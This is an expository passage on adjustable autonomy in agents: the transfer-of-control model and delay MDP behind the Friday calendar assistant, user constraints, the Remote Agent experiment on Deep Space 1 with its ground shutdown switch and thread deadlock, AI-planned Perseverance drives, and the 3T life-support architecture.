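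The Travel Elves had less need than Friday to infer their users' wishes, but they depended heavily on other people's websites. An agent extracted flight times from an airline's page with a *wrapper*, a program based on the page's layout. Even a minor change to the layout could break the wrapper. Knoblock's group built software that compared newly extracted data with patterns it had learned, and in a large test it detected 95 percent of the websites that had changed.

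The remaining 5 percent are a problem for any rule about when to ask. Friday could represent its uncertainty about whether a user was coming, but an agent with an undetected fault in its data has no indication that it should check. It could therefore tell a traveller that a delayed flight was on time.

In *Beyond the elves*, Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) write that things at DARPA "did not go exactly as planned", and describe what went wrong and the new research that resulted. Their article and the retrospective on the office assistants both appeared in *AI Magazine* Vol. 29 No. 2, whose editorial urged researchers to learn from what had gone wrong in their projects.

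## How transfer-of-control strategies are computed

The redesigned Friday could ask its user, wait, delay a meeting or decide alone, and it planned several of these steps ahead. Such a planned sequence is a *transfer-of-control strategy*. Scerri and colleagues built a mathematical model that gives the average value of any such strategy, so an agent can compare several before starting one.

A string of letters represents a strategy. A means that the agent decides, H means that the human user has the decision, and D means a coordination change, such as postponing a meeting. A number in brackets limits how many minutes a party keeps control. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits five minutes, then decides alone. Under HDA, it asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, then decides alone. If a string has no numbers, each change happens at the best possible moment. A strategy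 can also be a single letter, with the agent acting at once under A, or asking the user and waiting forever under H.

The first Friday agent followed the strategy H when it had learned to leave a decision to its user, and H(5)A after the researchers added the timer. The notation also covers agents that can't decide in time. In ADAH, an agent starts on the decision but is too busy with more urgent work to finish, so it postpones the meeting, tries again, and finally gives the decision to the user.

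### Four quantities

The value of a strategy depends on four quantities. The first is *decision quality* (EQ), the expected value of a decision made by a given party, including losses from mistakes. Suppose a correct decision about a meeting gains the team 10 points and a wrong one loses it 20. A user who is always right has a decision quality of 10, while an assistant that is right 80% of the time has a decision quality of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

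The second quantity is the probability that a party answers at a given time after being asked to make the decision. Friday's users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstations and an hour to answer a message on a handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

The *wait cost* (W) is what the team has lost by a given time because the decision has not been made. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. The coordination change, the last quantity, incurs a penalty but gains a certain amount of time. If Friday postpones a meeting by fifteen minutes, the wait cost afterwards grows only as fast as it would have fifteen minutes earlier.

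If a party answers at time *t*, the team receives the quality of that decision minus the wait cost so far. Averaging over all the times at which an answer might come gives the expected utility:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(*t*) × [EQ(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*

Here P(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*. For a strategy with several steps, the integral splits into one piece per step. "Ask, wait until time *T*, then decide alone" has two pieces:

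EU = ∫₀^*T* P(*t*) × [EQ(user) − W(*t*)] d*t* + S(*T*) × [EQ(agent) − W(*T*)]

S(*T*) is the chance that the user still hasn't answered at time *T*. The first part covers the cases in which she answers in time, and the second covers the rest. When there is no penalty for waiting, the model gives the same choices as the utility rule in Horvitz's LookOut, but the two can differ when there is one.

### When to take the decision back

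Scerri and colleagues mention that one can find the best moment for a transfer by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. For "ask, then decide alone", this leads to a simple rule. Let *r* be the user's response rate, meaning the chance per minute that she answers if she hasn't yet, and let both decision qualities stay constant. Then

dEU/d*T* = S(*T*) × [*r* × (EQ(user) − EQ(agent)) − W′(*T*)]

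where W′ is the growth of the wait cost per minute. The first term in the brackets is what the team can expect to gain from one more minute of waiting: the chance of an answer in that minute, multiplied by how much better the user's decision would be. The second term is what that minute costs. While the gain is larger, the agent should keep waiting. It should take the decision back when the two are equal, provided that the cost of each further minute keeps rising.

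For example, suppose the user's decisions have a quality of 10, the assistant's have a quality of 4, and the wait cost is W(*t*) = e^(0.1*t*) − 1, with *t* in minutes. The wait cost is zero when the assistant asks, about 1.7 points after ten minutes, and 6.4 after twenty. A user at her desk takes five minutes on average to reply, so *r* is 0.2, and each minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. The wait cost rises by only about 0.1 points a minute at first, but after 24.8 minutes it is rising by 1.2 points a minute, and the assistant should then decide alone.

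For a user with only a handheld, who takes an hour on average, a minute of waiting is worth a sixtieth of 6 points, or 0.1. The wait cost already grows that fast at the start, so the assistant should never ask. The expected utilities, all illustrative, are:

| Strategy | User at her desk | User with a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Ask, decide alone after 5 minutes | 7.40 | 3.86 |
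| Ask, decide alone after 24.8 minutes | 9.04 | −2.28 |
| Ask and wait for ever | 9.00 | Unbounded loss |

At the desk, a five-minute timer loses more than a point and a half because the assistant takes over while the user is still likely to answer. Taking over after 24.8 minutes is almost the same as never taking over, since the user has answered by then in all but 1 case in 144. With the handheld, the chance that the user has not answered halves about every 42 minutes, while the penalty for delay roughly doubles every 7, so the expected loss from waiting grows without limit.

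The first of Scerri and colleagues' three lemmas compares taking control back with never doing so. An agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some moment, the further wait cost it expects is greater than the difference between the user's decision quality and its own. In the desk example, this happens after 17.9 minutes. Deciding alone is then better than waiting forever, but until 24.8 minutes, waiting a little longer is better still.

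The lemma implies that time limits are sometimes useless. Suppose each minute of waiting loses the same number of points and the response rate never changes. If the assistant was right to ask and has no answer after ten minutes, it faces the same decision as before and should keep waiting. With the user at her desk, it should wait indefinitely if the delay loses 1 point a minute and act immediately if it loses 2. A time limit helps only if the loss per minute grows or an answer becomes less likely over time.

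An answer can become less likely as the user's silence continues. Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to its user being at her desk and having only her handheld. If she were at her desk, she would probably have answered within ten minutes, so after ten minutes of silence the probability that she is there has dropped to about 14 percent. The stopping rule still applies, but the response rate now falls as the silence continues, and the best limit is now about 9.6 minutes.

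Scerri and colleagues used a constant response rate in their own calculations. They consider this a reasonable approximation for people who move around a lot. After a long silence, a user is less likely to reply soon, and a constant rate does not account for this. Friday could partly make up for this because it tracked where its users were, but an agent without that information would wait too long.

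### When buying time pays

The second lemma concerns coordination changes. Adding one to a strategy pays if the wait cost it is expected to save is greater than its price. To see when this happens, suppose that the assistant in the example can postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes at the moment it asks. With that wait cost, the postponement cuts the growth of the cost to 22 percent of what it would have been. The table shows the value of the best time limit with and without the postponement, before subtracting its price (the figures are again illustrative):

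| Average reply time | Without postponing | With postponing | Most the postponement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.89 | 9.98 | 0.09 |
| 5 minutes | 9.04 | 9.78 | 0.74 |
| 20 minutes | 5.07 | 7.17 | 2.10 |
| 60 minutes | 4.00 | 4.66 | 0.66 |
| 240 minutes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

If the postponement costs 1 point, it is worthwhile only for the user who takes twenty minutes. Someone who answers in a minute doesn't need the extra time, and someone who takes four hours won't answer before it runs out. Scerri and colleagues found the same peak in the middle when they plotted the value of a coordination change in their own version of the model. They add that postponing is worthwhile in fewer situations if the wait cost grows more slowly than exponentially.

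Even if one postponement helps, a second may not. The first has already slowed the growth of the wait cost, so the second can reduce it less, and colleagues find each further delay of the same meeting more annoying. The third lemma is that there is still no fixed limit on the number of coordination changes, because for any number, some combination of costs, qualities and response rates makes exactly that number the best. A designer therefore has to work out the best number for each application.

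### No strategy is best everywhere

Together, the lemmas show that no strategy suits every situation, but they do not imply that complicated strategies are better than simple ones. To see how often strategies with several steps are worthwhile, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of between 3 and 25 parties, with random response rates, random decision qualities and a random penalty for coordination changes. One agent in each group could always decide instantly, but its decisions were worse than anyone else's. The researchers then searched for the best strategy for each group.

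When the wait cost grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually a single step, handing the decision to whoever would make it best. When it grew quickly, most of the best strategies had two steps, giving the best decision-maker a brief chance to decide before the agent took over. At rates in between, the length varied much more but was usually under eight actions. Overall, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 percent of cases.

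That percentage depends on how the researchers drew their random numbers. They gave every group an exponential wait cost and an instant but poor fallback, both of which favor asking someone and then taking the decision back. So the experiment shows that multi-step strategies aren't peculiar to one office, but it can't show how common they would be in practice.

Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with results from a robot experiment by Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues. In that experiment, an operator neglected a robot for varying lengths of time under four control systems, which ranged from remote control to full autonomy. The more autonomous systems suffered less from neglect. Scerri and colleagues represented each system as a strategy and got curves of a similar shape. They describe this as a prediction, but it is a weak test of the model because they already had the robot results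 and used one of them when they chose the decision qualities.

### The delay MDP

The formulas are enough to choose a strategy for a user who stays in one place. But users walk from their offices to the meeting room, or leave the building, and their response rates change as they do. Scerri and colleagues therefore turned the model into a Markov decision process, which can account for these movements.

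A basic state records who has control, whether that party has answered, and the time. The agent can transfer the decision to someone, wait, or make a coordination change, which in effect turns the clock back. The process ends when an answer arrives or the deadline passes. The agent's reward falls by the increase in the wait cost for each interval without an answer, and by a set penalty for each coordination change. At the end, the agent receives a reward equal to the quality of the decision. The best actions under these rewards match the best strategy in the original model.

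Friday's version for meetings, the *delay MDP*, also tracked the original time of the meeting, the current time, the status of the meeting and the location of the user. It had 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time so finely. Its rewards had four parts:

- a penalty for rescheduling, which depended on the length of the delay, the number of people attending and how soon the meeting was due to start
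- a penalty for keeping the others waiting, based on an estimate of when the user would arrive
- a reward if the meeting took place, and a further reward if the user was there
- a charge for each message to the user, higher for a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation.

Friday's sequence of asking, waiting and then announcing a fifteen-minute delay came from one of the resulting MDP policies. If the user moved in the meantime, Friday's next step could be different. One MDP policy therefore contains many strategies, and the user's movements determine which one Friday follows.

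To check the delay MDP against the simpler model, Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of four strategies for users who stayed put. They compared the results with what the MDP chose:

| User's location | A | H | HA | HDA | The MDP's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small meeting, active participant* | | | | | |
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
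| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| *Large meeting, passive participant* | | | | | |
| In the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| At the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Apart from initial delays, the MDP's choices match the highest values in the table, with a tie in one row. This comparison is generous, because the MDP began with two delays in four of the six cases. Scerri and colleagues explain that it delayed first to reduce its uncertainty, which the simpler model does not represent. Some of the matches also depend on very small differences, such as 42.05 against 41.9.

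The enormous losses under H come from the exponential wait cost. Scerri and colleagues chose an exponential because it made the mathematics cleaner, and they note that a polynomial would also make long delays much worse than short ones. A loss equal to 200 quadrillion points of decision quality is unrealistic for any meeting. The advice never to wait indefinitely is sound for an office, where the first version of Friday left people sitting in meeting rooms, but the table exaggerates how strongly the calculation supports it.

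### When Friday asks

Scerri and colleagues next varied the rewards and counted the states in which the MDP policy was to ask the user. As they raised the penalty for rescheduling, the count rose at first and then fell. When the penalty is low, a mistake does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very high, Friday can rule out rescheduling, so it again has little reason to ask. Asking is most useful in the middle range, where the right choice is unclear. With a higher penalty, Friday also announced more often that its user would not be coming, instead of giving her more time to arrive.

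Friday also asked most often when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was intermediate, but for a different reason. If the penalty is small, Friday's errors matter little, so it has little reason to ask. If the penalty is very large, Friday can't risk an unanswered question, so it acts alone even though its decision may be poor. Friday therefore consults people less once delay becomes harmful enough, which may trouble anyone who expects an agent to consult them more as the stakes rise.

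The third reward the researchers varied was the value of holding the meeting without the user. Small changes in it sometimes altered the MDP policy a great deal, but the settings Friday actually used were all in ranges where small changes made little difference. In another experiment, the researchers lengthened the average reply time. As they did, the number of states in which Friday asked for input stayed fairly flat, dropped sharply at a point that depended on the penalty for sending a message, and then levelled off.

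All of these counts weight every state equally, whether Friday reached it every morning or never. The experiments therefore show how the MDP policy changed, but not how often a user would have noticed.

The model also showed that Friday didn't need an MDP to auction presentation slots. The auctions had the same cost of waiting and a similar pattern of bids, so one strategy should have suited them all. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP with three lines of code for "wait for the team leader, then decide" and replayed the logs of three auctions. The two programs closed the auctions at similar times, with 25 and 26 percent of the available time left in the first, 14 and 20 percent in the second, and 29 and 23 percent in the third. The MDP reacted more to individual bids.

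### Constraints from users

An MDP policy depends on the accuracy of its probabilities and rewards, and a user may have better information. For instance, she might know that she always answers when she is in her office at the time of a meeting. She is unlikely to express that as a change to a reward function, and Friday might need many meetings to learn it. For such cases, Scerri and colleagues let users enter constraints through a form, covering either single actions or whole situations. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others specified circumstances in which it could do nothing except ask them.

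If a user's constraints together forbid every action available in some state, that state is forbidden too, and Friday must avoid any earlier action that might lead to it. The algorithm works backwards in this way until no forbidden state is reachable. It also works backwards from requirements, since Friday must choose actions that are certain to lead to what the user requires.

Friday puts prohibitions ahead of requirements, and both ahead of expected utility. It won't take a forbidden action, however large the reward. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, Friday obeys the prohibition and can notify the user. Scerri and colleagues prove that the algorithm respects the constraints whenever that is possible. The proof applies to the states and transitions in the MDP, so a user who forbids Friday to cancel meetings with her director still depends on the calendar entry identifying the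 director correctly.

To measure the effect, they merged all the users' constraints, ten in total, and applied them to a version of the delay MDP with 2,760 states. This eliminated 1,180 states and cut the average number of permitted actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly the square root of the original number, and computing the MDP policy took 28 percent less time. For a larger version with 4,400 states, it took 53 percent less time.

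The ten constraints still left a vast number of strategies, and no single user had been able or willing to supply that many constraints. The strategy therefore still had to be calculated, but a user could use constraints to overrule the calculation in the few cases she cared about.

### Estimates and correct answers

The designers estimated the response rates and decision qualities, and in the desk example a mistake about the response rate is far more serious than one about decision quality. If the user is wrong once in fifteen times, her decision quality falls from 10 to 8 and the best time limit falls from 24.8 minutes to 20.8, but an assistant that keeps the 24.8-minute limit loses less than a hundredth of a point. If the user has only her handheld and the assistant uses the response rate for her desk, it keeps the 24.8-minute limit and averages −2.28 points, when acting at once would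 have earned 4.

Strategies with more steps offer some protection against slow replies. Scerri and colleagues compared "ask, postpone, ask again, decide alone" with simply asking, and found that the longer strategy lost much less when replies were slow and delays were very harmful. An error in the agent's estimate of its own decision quality directly affects the stopping rule. An overconfident agent underestimates what the user would add, so it takes the decision back too soon.

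The delay MDP also assumed that users who answered were right. If a user asked for a fifteen-minute delay, Friday's calculation treated her as certain to arrive by the new start time. People often underestimate how late they will be, and a user stuck in traffic who asks for fifteen minutes may need thirty. The general model can represent this with a lower decision quality, but the delay MDP didn't, so it somewhat overestimated the value of asking.

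Scerri and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The model handles one decision at a time, although a user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. It does not account for what other agents are about to do. If a colleague's Friday is going to delay the meeting anyway, there is no need to interrupt anyone else. It also does not cover cases where an agent acts first and lets its user reverse the action.

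### Many aircraft and inconsistent decisions

The limit of one decision at a time becomes serious when a few people supervise many machines. If ten aircraft send an operator questions at once and each question takes five minutes, the last aircraft waits fifty minutes for an answer, nearly as long as Friday waited for a user to reply on a handheld.

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, apply transfer-of-control strategies to coordination decisions in large groups of uncrewed aircraft that have a small number of human operators. They represent each coordination job as an explicit role, instead of leaving it inside one monolithic protocol, so that software can work out which jobs would benefit from a person's input. The strategy for a decision travels with a mobile agent, a program that moves around the group until it either gets an answer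 from a person or makes the decision itself. They describe their results as initial.

Later work also revisited the assumption that the user's answer settles the matter. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) points out that people and agents may have very different views of the situation, which leads to inconsistent decisions. The calendar assistant could face this problem if the user replied that she would be on time while her GPS receiver showed her forty miles away. In the 2002 model, her answer ends the process and the assistant tells the others to expect her. An agent that can recognise the inconsistency must also decide whether to raise it with her. Doing so may prevent a mistake but takes time that the team may not have.

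Schurr and colleagues also address timing, since their teams face deadlines and can't know in advance how long a person's action will take. An MDP that divides time into intervals can change a decision only at the end of one, so an agent with five-minute steps would have to take control back after 20 or 25 minutes, even if the best moment was in between. Shorter steps are more precise but add states, which is why the delay MDP had 2,800 for a single meeting. RIAACT treats time as continuous instead.

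## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Radio delay makes a spacecraft's operators slow to respond, even when they are watching it closely. In late May 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 probe was 126 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal took 14 minutes to make the round trip (Rayman, 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) was using the probe to test twelve new technologies, including Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft for parts of one week by making its own plans to meet goals sent from the ground.

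Mission teams normally write a spacecraft's work as a long sequence of timed commands. If a device fails outside a few critical phases, the ground team usually has to step in. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the project's validation report, describes an alternative in which operators could tell the spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and to thrust 90 percent of the time, and leave the details to the software.

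### One goal, from Earth to the camera

Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner and scheduler turned goals into a plan, an executive carried it out, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All three worked from models, which are descriptions of the spacecraft's components and the rules for using them. For example, an engineer could specify once that the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting, and the planner would apply the rule to every plan.

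A fourth component, the mission manager, stored the goals and gave the planner the ones for the next few days. One goal in the flight experiment was to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit. According to the planner's model, this required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable targets and scheduled a task to photograph them. The camera had to stay pointed at each asteroid during the task, so the planner also scheduled a turn beforehand. It checked that the solar panels could power all the activities together. Making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's computer.

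The executive then broke the photography task into commands. It made sure the camera was on, ordered a number of pictures, and kept checking that the camera stayed on. The plan gave ranges for start and finish times, so a short delay didn't invalidate it.

Livingstone monitored these commands and predicted what the sensors should show after each one. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of working and broken components that would explain them. Suppose the executive turns the camera off, and the switch sensor still reads "on" but the current sensor shows no current. Either the switch sensor has failed, or the switch is stuck on and the current sensor has failed too. If each component fails once in 1,000 times (an illustrative figure), the single failure is about 1,000 times more likely, so Livingstone would diagnose a failed switch sensor.

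When the executive needed a repair, Livingstone recommended one step at a time, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. The photography task could usually continue once the repair worked. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the whole plan, put the spacecraft on standby, and requested a new plan that met as many goals as possible without the broken device.

Livingstone could sometimes recommend a way around a fault without identifying it exactly. For example, an error in the spacecraft's orientation might show only that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut. Livingstone could then recommend a way of steering that worked whichever valve was stuck.

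### Six levels and an off switch

Operators could run Remote Agent at six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the ground prepares | What the onboard planner does | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands for immediate use | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | A sequence of commands | Nothing | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | A complete plan | Nothing | Carries out the plan |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Carries out the plan |
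| 5 | A plan with some goals not worked out | Completes the plan | Carries out the plan |
| 6 | Goals | Makes the plan | Carries out the plan |

From level 2 upwards, the levels differ mainly in how much of the planning happens on board. None of them has the program propose an action and wait for approval, as level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale does. The operators chose the level. While the program was running, they could also change its goals, send single commands through the executive, or tell Livingstone that a broken switch was working again.

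The Remote Agent Experiment (RAX) manager, a program in the spacecraft's ordinary flight software, carried all messages between that software and Remote Agent. On a single command from the ground, it would cut off the messages and then shut Remote Agent down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this helped convince the mission's managers that ground controllers could easily recover control.

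The spacecraft's own fault protection could also shut Remote Agent down. The developers set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than fault protection, which gave it the first chance to make a repair. If Remote Agent took too long, fault protection terminated it and dealt with the fault. Like Friday's five-minute timer, this transferred control after a time limit, but from an experimental program to a more conventional one.

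The mission originally selected Remote Agent as part of its main flight software. In March 1997 it adopted the software from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission instead and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. This kept authority over the spacecraft outside Remote Agent.

### A shorter test

The developers intended to begin with a 12-hour run at level 3, using a plan made on the ground, and then let Remote Agent make its own plans for six days. In March 1999 the mission's managers told them not to switch the camera off after each use, because of possible thermal effects. The managers also limited thrusting to about 12 hours, because the spacecraft had to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July.

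The developers replaced the six-day run with a two-day one. In both versions they simulated a camera switch stuck on, but in the new one they kept the fault active throughout. Remote Agent could try to turn the camera off but never succeed, so the simulated fault also prevented it from breaking the managers' rule.

On 6 May an anomaly put the spacecraft into a safe state, and the mission team needed about a week to recover it. That left only one week for the experiment. The managers let the developers skip the 12-hour run, so Remote Agent's first flight went straight to the highest level of autonomy. Bernard and colleagues call this decision strong evidence of confidence in the program, though the lack of time may explain it just as well.

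### 17 and 18 May

On Monday 17 May, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, the developers received confirmation that Remote Agent was running. They soon became worried because the planner was backtracking (abandoning partial plans to try others) much more than it had in a ground test of the same run the day before. They later found that the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids from the one used in the test, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, and its plan was correct. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was surprisingly like the objections of people who distrust autonomy.

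Remote Agent then encountered the simulated camera fault. After repeated attempts to turn the camera off failed, it made a new plan that left the camera on. It turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, took the pictures and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The program was still running but no longer carrying out the plan. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, so the team used low-level commands to gather more information before ending the test. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of a JPL statement, gives 4:10 p.m. as the time of the command that halted it. By then Remote Agent had run for 29 hours and met about 70 percent of the objectives.

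The team found the cause by late afternoon. The executive ran several threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time, and two of them were waiting for each other. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how this happened. One thread checked whether an event had occurred since its last check and, if not, slept until the next one. If an event arrived in the brief gap between the check and the sleep, the thread missed it and went to sleep anyway. The other thread would produce another event only after a signal from the sleeping thread, so neither could continue.

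Programmers prevent this kind of deadlock by making the check and the sleep a *critical section*, which other threads can't interrupt. The developers had left it out. Livingstone could not help, because its models covered switches, valves and sensors but not the executive's threads.

### How the ground took control back

The first sign of the fault was a missing command, which the team noticed only because it knew when to expect it. Before the flight, the developers had prepared a file of the actions and low-level commands they expected from Remote Agent. The program also reported each step of the plan as it carried it out. Checking only that the program was running would have missed the fault. The more detailed reports let the team rule out the possibilities that Remote Agent had deliberately abandoned the plan or that a single command had been lost.

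The team then spent nine hours on diagnosis before it halted the experiment. It had time for this because the spacecraft was cruising, and an ion engine's thrust is so gentle that a few extra hours of it change the course only slightly. During an orbit insertion, when an engine has to fire at the right moment, a frozen executive could ruin the mission before anyone on Earth saw the problem. Even in this run, the spacecraft could not communicate while it was photographing asteroids, so a freeze then would have taken longer to notice.

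The team sent its questions through the executive, which fortunately could still handle low-level commands although it had stopped executing the plan. The command to stop Remote Agent didn't depend on the executive, because the RAX manager was outside Remote Agent and could shut it down even if none of its threads responded.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the program more credit for diagnosing the bug than Bernard and colleagues do. It quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, as saying that Remote Agent provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. Bernard and colleagues describe people working out the fault from the program's reports. That is a more modest achievement for the program, but it is a good argument for designing such reports early.

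### The patch that stayed on the ground

The developers quickly wrote a patch. In about ten hours overnight, they designed a six-hour run to meet the remaining objectives and tested it together with the patch. On Wednesday the mission's managers accepted the new run but refused the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough.

The run and the patch were tested on the same night, but the patch changed code that the developers had tested for months, while the run gave the existing code new instructions. The developers had also become cautious about late changes. Since January, a board of their senior members had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten.

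The managers also thought the bug was very unlikely to recur, based on experience with the ground test systems. JPL reports about 3,000 runs on Earth without the bug. If those runs had matched conditions in flight, they would imply a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 per run, with 95 percent confidence, and a failure on the first flight would have been a remarkable coincidence. More likely, the timing was different in space. Havelund and colleagues note that the order in which threads run is highly sensitive to the operating environment, so the ground runs were a poor guide to the risk on Friday.

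There was a better argument for flying without the patch. A second freeze would probably do little harm, since the team now knew what to look for and had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it happened. But a mistake in the patch might cause a fault nobody had seen before.

### 21 May

The second run, on Friday 21 May, contained three simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed. When a sensor gave a false reading, it correctly identified the sensor as faulty rather than the device being measured. When a thruster stuck shut, it switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster.

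Remote Agent also encountered a real fault while starting the ion engine, when a message confirming one of the steps failed to reach it. Because it treated a missing confirmation as a reason to stop, it sent the engine no further commands, and the lost message did no harm. It continued with the rest of the plan, but the engine didn't thrust that day. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause when they wrote their report, though they had known that the program was vulnerable to lost messages. They write that repeating the sensor readings periodically would have avoided the problem.

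The developers report that the two runs together met 100 percent of the objectives. Each objective was a capability, such as making plans on board or recognising a failed plan, and had to be demonstrated only once. Thrusting had been part of Friday's plan, but Rayman explains that Remote Agent had already started the engine earlier in the week. The result shows that each capability worked at least once in flight, but 35 hours of operation provide little evidence of how reliable any of them was.

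### What formal verification caught

Two years before the flight, a separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found a bug of the same form in another part of the executive. According to Havelund and colleagues, the group used SPIN, a *model checker*. A model checker takes a simplified version of a program and explores every order in which its threads could run, including orders that might never occur in thousands of tests.

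The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Checking the model took another week and revealed four concurrency errors and one efficiency problem. The programmers acknowledged that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

The 1997 work could not have caught the bug that stopped the flight test, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after that work ended. The group was evaluating the method. It had not been assigned to verify the whole executive and did not have the staff to do so. As a result, a known type of error recurred in code that nobody had checked for it.

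After the failure in flight, the Ames group tried to find the bug without being told where it was. The group received the source code on the Friday of the second run. Some members read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to colleagues, who built a model over the weekend. By Sunday morning, the model checker had found the deadlock.

It helped that the group knew the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and that people on both sides of the exercise recognised the pattern from 1997. Human readers had already narrowed the search considerably before the model checker proved their suspicion right. Neither exercise dealt with the message lost on Friday or with the planner, which in late ground tests failed to find a plan in time for about 0.5 percent of possible starting times.

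Formal verification has remained a small part of the work on later missions. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reviews NASA's autonomous flight software and finds that teams relied mostly on testing and expert review, with some automatic checks of the source code. A model checker needs an exact statement of what the software should do, which takes a great deal of effort to write and may itself be wrong.

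### MAPGEN and the Perseverance drives

Some later spacecraft did make plans on board. Chien describes software on the satellite Earth Observing One that analysed images and changed the satellite's plan in response. NASA intended the software as a six-month demonstration but used it to run the mission until 2017.

The teams for the two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004 did more of their planning on Earth. They planned the rovers' activities together with MAPGEN, a mixed-initiative planner, much as users of TRAINS-95 had planned railway routes.

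People have also planned the rovers' drives by studying the terrain and marking waypoints, typically no more than 100 metres apart (Space.com, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*). On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover instead followed routes that generative AI had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first such drives. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers at JPL used the company's language model Claude to plot the route and write the commands.

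People still reviewed the plans before sending them. *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that engineers made minor edits and checked more than 500,000 variables in a simulation of the rover. Perseverance also made some decisions itself. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows planners why the rover chose one path over others during its 246-metre drive on 10 December.

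On Remote Agent's scale, these drives were closest to level 3, because the rover received a finished plan. The language model took over a job that people had done on the ground, and they could still correct its work before the rover moved.

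## Life-support control at Johnson Space Center

*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) sets out what control software would need to do to run life support on a Mars base. The system would have to run for nearly two years, compared with the roughly 35 hours that Remote Agent controlled its spacecraft, and the crew would repeatedly interrupt it to recalibrate sensors and replace worn parts.

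One NASA timeline for a Mars mission gave each crew member an hour a day to monitor, inspect and repair the base's systems. In a 90-day ground test with far fewer systems than a base would have, four people spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even with engineers supporting them around the clock. A crew on Mars would therefore have no time left to monitor the systems.

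Dorais and colleagues held that a machine's autonomy depends on how complex its commands are, how many subsystems it controls, when it overrides a person, and how long it runs alone. They wanted people to be able to intervene at any level of detail but rarely need to. The crew therefore had to be able to switch off part of the control system for a repair while the rest maintained at least minimal life support.

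### Skills, sequencer and planner

The engineers at Johnson Space Center used an architecture called 3T, for its three tiers. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes it as a robot architecture that had been in development for eight years. The bottom tier consists of *skills*, small programs that read sensors and drive pumps and valves. The middle tier, the *sequencer*, chooses and orders the steps of a task from a library of procedures. The top tier, the *planner*, works out which tasks are needed, hours or months ahead.

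To turn a valve, the sequencer first checks its position. If the valve is already where it should be, the step is complete. Otherwise the sequencer activates the skill that turns the valve and waits for a sensor to confirm the new position. If no confirmation arrives within a time limit, the step fails and the sequencer tries another method, or puts the equipment into a safe state if none works. The planner can then make a new plan that allows for the failure.

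A person can replace any tier while the others keep running:

| Tier | Its job in life support | What a person can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Schedule crops and waste burning | Choose the goals and the control strategy |
| Sequencer | Carry out a procedure, such as flushing brine from a filter | Order the steps by hand, or start a single procedure |
| Skills | Hold a gas level, turn a valve | Command one pump, valve or relay |

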